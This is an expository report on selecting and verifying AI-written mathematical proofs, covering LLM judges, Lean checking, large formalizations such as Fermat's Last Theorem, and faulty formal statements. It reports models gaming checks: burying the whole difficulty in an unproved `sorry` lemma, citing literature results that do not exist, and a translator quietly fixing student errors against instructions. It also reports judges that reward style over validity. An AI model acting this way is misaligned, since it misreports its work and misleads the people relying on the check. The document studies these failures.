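The olympiad rule accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments accept it, and it rejects four out of five valid proofs. It would be a poor filter for a fixed set of candidates, but in this system a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where it can be rewritten or submitted at the end, while a wrongly accepted proof stops the search. Allowing two dissenting judgments would have let in about as many additional invalid proofs as valid ones.

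These rates apply to an unusually difficult selection of proofs, and they are only as reliable as the jury. At the olympiad, the total was about 32 points by both the system's own judgments and the jury's. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the two extra points, which came from Problems 3 and 6, to a blind spot that all these models share.

A first filter that used less compute turned out to be risky, because a draft's first score is a poor guide to how easily the model can repair it. Moshkov and colleagues tested a version that judged each first-round proof only three times and kept the best 32 for rewriting. In 44% of the problems that the standard system had solved in later rounds, the filter discarded the draft that the standard system had turned into an accepted proof. Experts read 14 of these accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct.

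### Why selection favours plausible false proofs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates and five are valid. The judge detects errors in 98% of the invalid ones and gives them low scores. It misses the errors in the other 2%, about 20 candidates, and scores them as high as the valid proofs. The top group then contains five valid proofs and about 20 invalid ones, so the selected proof is invalid about four times out of five.

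This judge could easily find most errors in the original pile, so if the winner contains an error, it is almost certainly one the judge cannot find. Iyengar shows that when a system keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, its success rate approaches the share of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct. A judge that is good on average may be poor in that range. In one comparison, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges achieved 86–93% on competition mathematics, but only about 43% on graduate-level science questions, where a single call to one judge achieved 46–49%.

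Rewriting can make the problem worse. A rewrite that raises a proof's score may have fixed the error or replaced it with one the judge misses, and the loop keeps the rewrite either way. The olympiad system could write up to 1,728 proofs per problem in eight rounds, so even with a small false pass rate, it had many chances to accept a bad proof.

#### Judges that reward style

Which answer gets selected depends on what the verifier responds to. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compared several deliberately weakened verifiers. With a perfect verifier, the answer chosen from 32 was correct 77.2% of the time. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%. A verifier that checked only an answer's format reached 21.3%, about the same as choosing at random.

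Mahdavi and colleagues found signs that training pushes judges of proofs in this direction. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on proofs that people had labelled valid or invalid. On a separate set of competition proofs, its *precision*, the share of the proofs it passed that were valid, rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on solutions to problems with known final answers, half of them correct. On these, its precision went from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

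The trained judge was much stricter on this second test. Based on the published figures, it passed 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, and 10% of those with wrong answers, down from 44%. Some of the rejected solutions may have had right answers but bad reasoning. But a judge that had become better at following the mathematics should have passed a clearly higher share of right answers than before. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had mainly learned to recognize an inadequate style of proof, such as one that leaves out justifications.

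The training data may have encouraged this. On test proofs from the same collection, a rule that used only one word in the problem and one formatting mark in the proof was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 as a judge. Ma and colleagues saw a related failure in ProofGrader, which sometimes rewarded sophisticated-looking arguments whose central claims were false.

#### When a model judges its own proofs

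Models tend to be poor judges of their own proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, four models each judged proofs written by all four, and three of them were the least accurate judges of their own proofs. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, while the other models judged between 79.1% and 91.6% of them correctly.

Ma and colleagues compared three judges and found that each was least accurate on its own model's proofs, though not always because it scored them too high. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and DeepSeek-R1 scored its own 0.99 too high, but o3 scored its own 0.37 too low.

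### Using a different model as judge

An obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics and logic. They measured how much more accurate a model's answers become if it keeps trying until the judge passes one. Accuracy rose most with judges from other families and least when models judged themselves. Models that solved problems better were more likely to pass wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to pass those from other families.

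*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A panel of other models chose better answers than a majority vote among the generator's own attempts, and on one competition the advantage grew from 6.6 percentage points with four attempts to 20 with twelve. A model that judged its own answers gained almost nothing. Both studies used problems with final answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the remedy works for proofs.

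A model may object less to its own work without being biased. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged suspicious reasoning in 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. But two outside judges flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was harsher on its own work than they were. The study nevertheless barred models from judging themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured whether judges prefer text from their own model family, but it used only open-ended questions and warns that results may differ for mathematics.

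The judges should miss different errors, and choosing them from different companies does not guarantee that. In the Nemotron test, the example-trained version passed eight invalid proofs. The reinforcement-trained version, which comes from the same model, rejected six of them, while the general version rejected only two.

How a system combines its judges also matters. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging scores from different judges usually did no better than using the best judge alone. A unanimity rule instead lets any single judge reject a proof. This rule helped Xu and colleagues on their open problem, where one judge approved three supposed solutions that GPT rejected. With that judge alone, the system would have announced a solution three times.

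The mathematician Najib Idrissi similarly gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks what is wrong with it before reading it critically (*YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, 2026). The objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation.

### Keeping a judge out of the search

Once a system has rewritten a proof to satisfy a judge, that judge's approval is weaker evidence that the proof is valid. A *held-out judge* sees only the result of the search, so the search has not adapted the proof to satisfy that judge.

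The outside jury played this role in the Nemotron test. The system had accepted proofs for 25 of the 30 problems, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one lost a point for a minor formality, and one got zero because it relied on a false claim about symmetry. There is an explicit counterexample to that proof's conclusion. Each of the three Nemotron versions had judged the proof eight times, and all 24 judgments missed the error and gave it full marks.

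A held-out judge loses this advantage if the developers keep using it to choose among results, because it then becomes part of the selection. It can also miss the same errors as the search judges, as the jury apparently did on Problems 3 and 6. Or it may simply be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority of five judgments did not fix this.

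### Returning nothing

A system can also decline to return a proof when no candidate is good enough. Generators seldom do this themselves. Among more than 1,700 invalid proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. The rule for selecting a proof therefore has to specify when to return none.

Whether to let a system return no proof depends on how much harm a wrong proof does. An olympiad contestant loses nothing by submitting a doubtful solution and may earn partial credit. On the 30 test problems, the Nemotron system earned 167 of 210 points from its accepted proofs, and submitting its best rejected proof on each of the other five problems added 21 more. A mathematician with an open problem might spend two days checking each of five proofs like those, without knowing that some were incomplete. First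 Proof gives negative marks for wrong proofs, so returning nothing is sometimes worthwhile.

Strict rules also reject correct work, especially when there are few candidates. In a test Iyengar reports, an AI agent tried to repair software faults. With one attempt per fault, submitting every attempt repaired 32.5% of the faults, while submitting only those a judge passed repaired 25.1%. The best policy was no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two, and a stricter judge for four or more. The test scored a wrong repair the same as no repair, so it understates the value of submitting nothing when a wrong result does harm.

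If a system returns no proof, it should at least report why. "No candidate passed" may mean that the judges found errors in every proof or, as in most of the cases that Xu and colleagues examined, that one judge failed to reply. Showing the best rejected proof with the objections to it, clearly marked as rejected, would let a specialist decide whether to try to repair it. None of this helps when every judge approves an invalid proof, because the system then has no signal that the proof is wrong.

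## How a proof checker works and how much it can cover

Unlike a language-model judge, a proof checker tests each step with a fixed calculation, so a persuasive style doesn't affect the result. The hard part is producing a formal proof for it to check.

### Statements as types and proofs as terms

In Lean, every expression has a *type*, which specifies what kind of thing it is. For example, 7 has the type Nat, the natural numbers. A statement such as "2 divides 6" is also a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs. Proving a statement therefore means writing an expression, or *term*, of that type. If the axioms are consistent, a false statement is a type with no terms.

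The statement "if A, then B" is the type of functions that take a proof of A and return a proof of B. Applying such a function to a proof of A corresponds to the step in Hilbert's definition that derives B from A and A ⇒ B.

The example from Hilbert's definition, that a number divisible by 4 is even, takes two lines. The symbol ∣ means "divides".

```lean
theorem even_of_four (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n :=
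  Nat.dvd_trans ⟨2, rfl⟩ h
```

The first line states that for any natural number n, given a proof h that 4 divides n, 2 divides n. The second line is the proof. `Nat.dvd_trans` is a library theorem that takes a proof that a divides b and a proof that b divides c, and returns a proof that a divides c. The first input, `⟨2, rfl⟩`, proves that 2 divides 4. It consists of the multiplier 2 and the term `rfl`, which makes Lean confirm by calculation that 4 = 2 × 2. The second input is h.

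The kernel works out the type of the whole term. The inputs have the types 2 ∣ 4 and 4 ∣ n, so the result has the type 2 ∣ n. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had written 3 instead of 2, Lean would have reported an error, because 2 × 3 is not 4. A research-level proof needs an enormous number of such comparisons, but each is just as mechanical.

Authors seldom write long proofs as terms. They use *tactics*, which are programs that build terms for them:

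```lean
theorem even_of_four (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` handles arithmetic with whole numbers. It searches for a proof and produces a term, usually longer than one a person would write. A tactic can be complicated and contain mistakes, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance depends on the kernel's check of the term the tactic produces. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a bad term. The same applies to a language model that writes Lean. However the model produces a term, the kernel will reject it if it does not have the right type.

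### Placeholders and added axioms

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`. The following theorem is false, since 2 divides 2 but 4 does not:

```lean
theorem four_of_even (n : Nat) (h : 2 ∣ n) : 4 ∣ n := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles a proof that contains the placeholder `sorry`, but it gives a warning. The placeholder relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. This lets the author confirm that the outline of a proof fits together before filling in the gaps.

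An author can also add an axiom openly:

```lean
axiom shortcut (n : Nat) (h : 2 ∣ n) : 4 ∣ n

theorem four_of_even (n : Nat) (h : 2 ∣ n) : 4 ∣ n :=
  shortcut n h
```

The kernel accepts this theorem, and Lean gives no warning, because the term has the right type once the axiom is in place. The command `#print axioms four_of_even` reveals the problem by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, here `shortcut`.

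Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One makes statements equal if each implies the other, one concerns equivalence classes, and one lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. Anyone who accepts Lean proofs from an AI system can therefore reject all proofs that use any other axiom. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a test of language models on open conjectures, applies this rule automatically. Its checking program also compares the theorem with a separate copy of the original statement, in case the model has changed it. It then runs every part of the proof through a fresh kernel, because a Lean program can insert a theorem into the working environment without the kernel checking it.

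### Searching with a false pass rate of zero

If the formal statement is right and the kernel is sound, the false pass rate is zero, so any proof that passes can be selected without further checking. Both conditions can fail. For example, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean.

Finding a valid proof then takes one reading at any base rate. Extra candidates no longer lower the quality of the proofs that pass, so the only reason to stop searching is the cost. If one formal candidate in 1,000 is valid, a system that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding a valid proof, and one that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. In the earlier example of 100 open problems, where a judge made about 73 appear solved, a proof checker would pass proofs of the three solvable problems and nothing else.

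Repeated rewriting also becomes safe, because a Lean file that the kernel accepts is a proof, however many failed versions came before.

A rejection carries much less information. The kernel rejects a proof with a single missing step, even if a mathematician could supply it in a minute. A checker can also run out of time or memory on a valid proof. Adamczewski found two proofs that one checker rejected only because it reached its resource limits. A second checker accepted both. In *h1* (2026), which describes a system for finding Lean proofs, every attempt at one Erdős problem hit Lean's time limit. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the statement is false or that the prose argument is wrong.

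### Two routes to a formal proof

A system can write the proof in Lean from the start, or someone can write it in prose and have it translated afterwards. Both routes rely on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain together. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Mathlib covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate-level material.

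Writing a proof in Lean from the start requires a formal statement, so Mathlib must contain the definitions that the statement uses, or the author must add them. The system can then look for any proof, and can choose one that uses theorems already in Mathlib.

Translating a prose proof leaves less freedom than discovering a new one. If the proof cites a theorem from a 1978 paper, the translator must find that theorem in Mathlib, prove it, or avoid using it. But the translator starts with an argument that may well be correct.

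The specialist's hundred candidates are all meant to prove the same statement, so they could share one formal statement and one set of definitions. Their arguments differ, however, so each needs its own translation.

### Searching for proofs in Lean

Google DeepMind tested the first route by running its system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Erdős problems that had formal statements in an open collection at the time (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). It solved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

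The system starts from a file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A language model edits the file. After each turn, Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next edit. The model may add lemmas that still contain `sorry`, so it can test a plan before working out the details. If gaps remain when a session ends, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session continues from there.

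The full version can also send a gap to AlphaProof, a specialized program that tries to prove or disprove short Lean statements, and it keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs. The kernel can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, so another language model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Unlike the judges described earlier, this model only guides the search and doesn't decide which proofs the system finally accepts.

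One of the nine problems shows how the model, AlphaProof and the kernel work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers with the same property in base 4. The problem, open since 1996, is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that from some point on they always make up at least some fixed, nonzero share of the numbers counted so far. The model guessed that they do not and wrote a proof with several gaps. AlphaProof filled all but one, which contained the main difficulty. The model split that gap into three lemmas, one of which is that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4. AlphaProof proved all three, and the kernel accepted the result.

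When the model failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one lemma that reworded the goal, then left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this did not help. In other cases, it justified a `sorry` by calling the lemma a known result from the literature, but people who looked found that no such result existed. Yang and colleagues' judges often missed this fault in prose, but in Lean the gap remains visible and the proof does not pass.

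The cost per solved problem does not include the 344 failed searches. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of statements, reports a cost of up to $100 per problem in a test with a development version of the system. If each failed search had cost $100, the failures would add about $3,800 to the cost of each of the nine solved problems.

#### Simpler systems and easier problems

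Tsoukalas and colleagues later found that a much simpler version, with only a language model and the Lean compiler, also solved all nine problems. It cost two to five times as much on two of the harder problems but was cheaper on most of the others. The same version with smaller language models solved none, so the strength of the model mattered more than the rest of the system.

Adamczewski's results support the same conclusion. They concern 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and their properties. AlphaProof Nexus had proved 44 of them. Claude Opus 4.8, with little more than a text editor and a command line, settled 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture. A model could settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation.

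Each success cost $10 on average. If the 345 failures each used the full $50 limit, the total cost was about $130 per settled conjecture. Each tenfold increase in the limit settles roughly ten percentage points more of the conjectures.

These conjectures are probably much easier than most open problems. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, which suggests that few people had tried to prove them. They also mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which are easy to state in Lean.

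### Formalizing finished proofs

In August 2026, OpenAI used the second route for ten results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The tokens used to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000. This figure excludes the cost of formalization and of any problems the model failed to solve.

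The ten results range well beyond conjectures about whole numbers. They include a bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, a theorem about two-player quantum games and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns the algebras that certain infinite groups generate. Checking all ten in prose would require experts from several fields. With the Lean files, a computer can check the proofs, and the experts can concentrate on whether the ten statements are the right ones.

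Other teams have formalized work on a smaller scale. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. A commercial system, Aristotle, had failed on both papers after tens of hours. In March 2026, one mathematician and a group of AI agents took ten days to formalize a theorem on steady states in plasma physics, which is listed in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. The mathematician wrote 229 prompts, and the computing cost about $6,300.

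The table gives the lengths of these proofs and of four much larger ones. Liu reports the lengths for the Riemann hypothesis and for the two results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

| Result | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Steady states in plasma physics | 10,445 |
| Seven theorems on Erdős problems | 27,093 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an external force | about 230,000 |
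| Navier–Stokes blowup without an external force | about 600,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not quite follow either route. Alpöge released it as a Lean file with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper, so referees had no complete prose proof to read.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

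Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. A reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version, and Wiles took a year to repair it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024. The project has funding until 2029, and by then it aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

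Claude agents finished a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a final count of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The run used about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

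Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements as a network in which each statement links to the ones its proof uses. An agent can assume those linked statements even if nobody has proved them yet, so dozens of agents could work at once without reading each other's proofs.

This arrangement makes mistakes in the intermediate statements less dangerous than they would be in prose. A false lemma cannot be proved, so the main theorem stays open until another agent finds a way around it. The mistake wastes effort but cannot make the final theorem false. To avoid that waste, agents still reviewed most statements before anyone worked on them. On the last day, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma by cancelling a map on the wrong side of an equation, and it posted a correction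 after another agent objected.

Because the platform had checked each theorem separately, Anthropic then compiled everything as one project. The build was set to fail if the theorem depended on any `sorry` or on anything beyond the three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. A second kernel, written by a different developer in another programming language, also accepted every part of the proof.

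A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 563 core-hours. That is far more computing than most proofs need, but anyone with access to a large server can repeat it.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard said the result tells us nothing about mathematics and everything about what formalization can now do. The second point matters more for choosing among candidate proofs. Wiles's proof relies on a great deal of earlier work that Mathlib did not contain, and the agents built what they needed. If they can do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, a well-funded team should usually be able to formalize a thirty-page candidate that depends on a few missing theorems.

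It is less clear whether one specialist could do this. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem with three personal subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. At that rate, a hundred candidates of similar difficulty would take 300 days, so the specialist would still want a language-model judge to choose which ones to formalize first.

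### Several candidate answers in one task

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a model may suggest several answers. The usual procedure is to write a separate formal statement for each answer and try to prove each one, although normally at most one is correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) showed how to combine these attempts.

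The system writes one formal statement with a blank where the answer goes. A specially trained model receives this template and all the candidate answers. It writes a single proof and lists the answers for which it expects the proof to work. Lean then checks the proof with only those answers filled in. If none of the candidates looks right, the model may propose a new answer.

New answers create a loophole. Asked for all x with x² = 4, a model could reply "all x such that x² = 4", and Lean would accept a proof of this because it is true. Lin and colleagues therefore allow a new answer only when it and all the candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals.

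On 630 competition problems, the method needed about 16,400 tokens per problem to match the accuracy that the usual procedure reached with 104,700. It also cut Lean's checking time to 45% of the usual procedure's. When both methods had eight attempts per problem, the combined method found more correct answers because it considered all the candidates in every attempt. With the weakest model supplying the answers, the share of problems solved rose from 34.6% to 40.5%.

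The combined method can also reveal a wrong formal statement when Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a problem that has only one. In one example, 12 candies are shared out and each child gets 4, so there are 3 children. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

The savings are greatest when the candidates' formal statements differ only in a number, and they shrink when each answer needs a different kind of argument. For the specialist's hundred candidates, the statement is already fixed, so there is no blank to fill in. The method would be more useful earlier, when nobody knows which value of a constant to prove.

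### Checking prose one step at a time

If the goal is only a formal proof of the theorem, a translator can repair or replace the original argument. But a translation meant to test whether a particular prose proof is valid has to follow that proof closely, mistakes included. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that attempts this for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course.

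The student writes a proof in ordinary language. A language model works out what ambiguous phrases refer to and splits the text into small steps. It then turns each step into a Lean lemma with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, and another model tries to fill in the proof. If every step is proved, the system tests whether the steps together prove the theorem. Finally, it translates Lean's response back into ordinary language, so the student doesn't have to read Lean.

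Guo and colleagues collected 137 proofs from 23 sessions with students. Experts judged 56 fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step and 24 incomplete. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and four as incomplete, a false negative rate of 27%.

It did much better on individual steps, rejecting only 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But the proofs had about eight steps on average, and if each correct step has a 4% chance of rejection, more than a quarter of correct eight-step proofs will have at least one step rejected. A correct proof with 300 steps would almost never pass on the first attempt, which is one reason large formalizations need so many retries.

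Most of these rejections happened because the system failed to find a proof. LeanSide used fast models so that students would not have to wait, and gave the models a library of lemmas from the expected solutions. A student who took an unusual route might need a lemma missing from the library. Other rejections came from details that people leave out. If a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that these were matrices, the system might treat them as ordinary numbers.

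The translation mistakes were more worrying for proof selection. LeanSide changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but nearly a fifth of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a slip that left the dimensions mismatched, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. Lean would not accept the faulty claim even as a statement, so the model kept editing it until it compiled. This quietly corrected the slip, despite instructions to preserve errors.

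These were short exercises with known solutions, and a stronger model would probably reject fewer correct steps. It might also be better at repairing faulty steps without anybody noticing. Such repairs are fine for a specialist who only wants to know that the theorem is true, since the formal proof is valid either way, but they are a problem for a referee deciding whether to publish the prose, because they hide its errors.

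### What remained hard in late 2026

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that their successes were concentrated in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. Later results cover a much wider range. OpenAI's ten proofs include results in operator algebras and quantum complexity, and Liu describes a Lean formalization of a 108-page construction in complex geometry. I am therefore wary of calling any large area of mathematics impossible to formalize.

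The difficult areas are those where even stating a theorem requires a long chain of definitions that Mathlib lacks, as in much of modern arithmetic geometry. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had to build modular curves, their Jacobians and Néron models, all standard objects for specialists. The benchmark that Lean's developers maintain avoids such problems by asking for theorems whose statements need mostly existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of new ones.

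When a proof relies on heavy computation, Lean can run the calculation quickly as compiled code, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom, which strict checkers such as Adamczewski's reject. Otherwise the kernel has to check the calculation itself, which can be far slower. Authors can sometimes avoid the slow check by finding a certificate that is easier to check than the original calculation.

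The code from one large formalization does not necessarily make the next one easier. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on, but the Fermat code is far below Mathlib's standards. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word repeats, and that many famous theorems appeared only in the special cases the proof needed. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

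Mathlib is meant to contain general theorems that people can read and maintain, and human reviewers examine every contribution. It had more than 2,600 open contributions in mid-2026. Agents can write missing definitions in days, but the speed of human review limits how fast the shared library can grow.

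## What a passed formal check leaves open

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. The checking program could also have a bug that lets a false proof through. Mathematicians ran into both problems in 2026, and the two have different remedies.

### A statement that is too easy to prove

The perfect cuboid problem asks whether a rectangular box can have whole-number edges, whole-number diagonals on every face and a whole-number diagonal through its interior. A translator might put the question into Lean like this:

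```lean
theorem perfect_box : ∃ a b c d e f g : Nat,
    a^2 + b^2 = d^2 ∧ a^2 + c^2 = e^2 ∧
    b^2 + c^2 = f^2 ∧ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = g^2 :=
  ⟨3, 4, 0, 5, 3, 4, 5, by decide⟩
```

The edges are a, b and c, the face diagonals are d, e and f, and the interior diagonal is g. Lean accepts the proof in the last line, which describes a box measuring 3 by 4 by 0. The four equations hold, but a box with no height is only a rectangle. The translator forgot to require positive edge lengths, which anyone reading about a box would assume. Adding `0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c` to the statement restores the intended problem.

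Anyone who reads this proof will notice the zero, but it would be much harder to notice in a 200,000-line proof that used the loophole in one lemma. Searching through many candidates increases the danger. When a statement is faulty, a proof that exploits the fault is usually far easier to find than the intended one, so a system that tries thousands of proofs will probably return it.

A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. For example, any claim about all prime numbers between 24 and 28 is true, because there are none.

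A statement that looks right may still depend on a strange definition. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gives a two-line file in which Lean accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication, so the theorem actually means 1 × 0 = 0. Lean still displays it with a plus sign, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. Checking a statement therefore requires checking the definitions behind it too.

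### How often formal statements are wrong

Experts make these mistakes even when they work slowly. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues formalized the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal, without the proofs, in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). They spent ten months writing the statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they then used to look for errors, found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The team corrected these before releasing the collection, and nobody has found another since.

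For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem allows polynomials in zero variables, in which case one of the two sets it relates can be empty while the other contains the zero polynomial. Another bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm, which fails when the logarithm is zero. Specialists correct such slips as they read, but a formal statement has to include the missing assumption.

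The collection of open problems described in *Formal Conjectures* held 3,604 statements in early October 2026. By then, according to Browning and colleagues, its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to faulty statements, about one for every seven statements in the collection. A much smaller test in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) produced seven formalizations that compiled, but a hand check found three unfaithful. One had `sorry` inside its central definition, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and one made the theorem's probability concepts trivial. The four faithful ones all came from papers used to choose the translating model, so this sample is weak evidence of the usual error rate.

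Sometimes the original text doesn't make clear what the formal statement should be. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields rely on unwritten conventions. For example, a paper may refer to a "solution" of a differential equation without specifying whether the solution must be smooth or may satisfy the equation only in a weaker, averaged sense. The team had to ask several authors what they had meant. That may be impossible for open problems posed decades ago, as many of Erdős's were.

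### What people still have to read

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three layers of verification. A kernel checks whether the proof follows from the axioms. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language checks whether the formal statement expresses the original question. The mathematical community then judges over a longer period whether the result matters.

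Kallel and El Louadi estimated how much work the middle layer takes by measuring the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. OpenAI put the statements in twelve files, separate from the proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person has to read about one byte for every 379 that the kernel checks. The longest statement file is under 11 KB.

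The files are harder to read than their length suggests, because they contain 218 definitions written for the project to support 38 theorem statements. Many people have read and used the definitions in Mathlib, but these new ones have no such history, so a reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term. The amount of work varies by file, since the one on spherical codes has 60 new definitions and the one on Ramsey numbers has three.

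OpenAI's records describe the project as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents had checked it. Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that no human specialist had audited the statements, though they acknowledge that unpublished human reviews may exist.

A referee who works through a prose proof has to understand the objects in it, and will probably notice if the theorem is about the wrong ones. When a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody has to read the argument, so someone has to examine the statement separately.

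#### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement and its proof can depart from the original question:

- A quantifier is in the wrong place. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c may depend on the packing. The intended statement had one c for all packings.
- The translator replaces the question with a more convenient one. The Kepler project bounded density inside a finite container instead of formalizing density as a limit, and people had to check informally that this gives the usual statement.
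- The statement uses its own definition of a standard notion instead of the library's.
- The statement covers fewer cases than it should. Lean sorts its types into levels, and OpenAI's definition of a property of groups considers only spaces at the same level as the group.
- The statement includes the right condition, but there is doubt about whether the constructed object satisfies it in the intended sense.
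- The statement depends on a special encoding of computation. OpenAI's theorem on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a grid nearest to a given point, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP.

Not every mismatch matters. Either version of the Kepler statement implies that no packing has a limiting density above π/√18, because c/r shrinks to zero for any particular packing as r grows. The restriction to one level should also be harmless for countable groups, because the spaces that matter for them are small enough to exist at the lowest level. But Lean cannot determine whether a difference is harmless, so someone who knows the mathematics has to judge that.

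### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The fifth item on that list came from an argument over one of OpenAI's August results. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group is *ICC* and has a rigidity condition called property (T). A group is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes", if for every element g except the identity there are infinitely many different elements of the form hgh⁻¹.

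On 1 August, OpenAI announced a counterexample, an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared online claiming that the groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected it, and other readers pointed out what looked like an error in its group theory. The critique appeared to be machine-generated, and its stated institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi wrote that after four weeks there was no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and reported what it meant.

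They took no side on the mathematics, but their description of the file weakens the critique considerably. The statement requires the groups to be ICC and defines this in the standard way, so if the kernel is sound, it has checked that the groups are ICC. A critic would have to find a fault in a definition or in the kernel, rather than object to how the proof establishes the condition.

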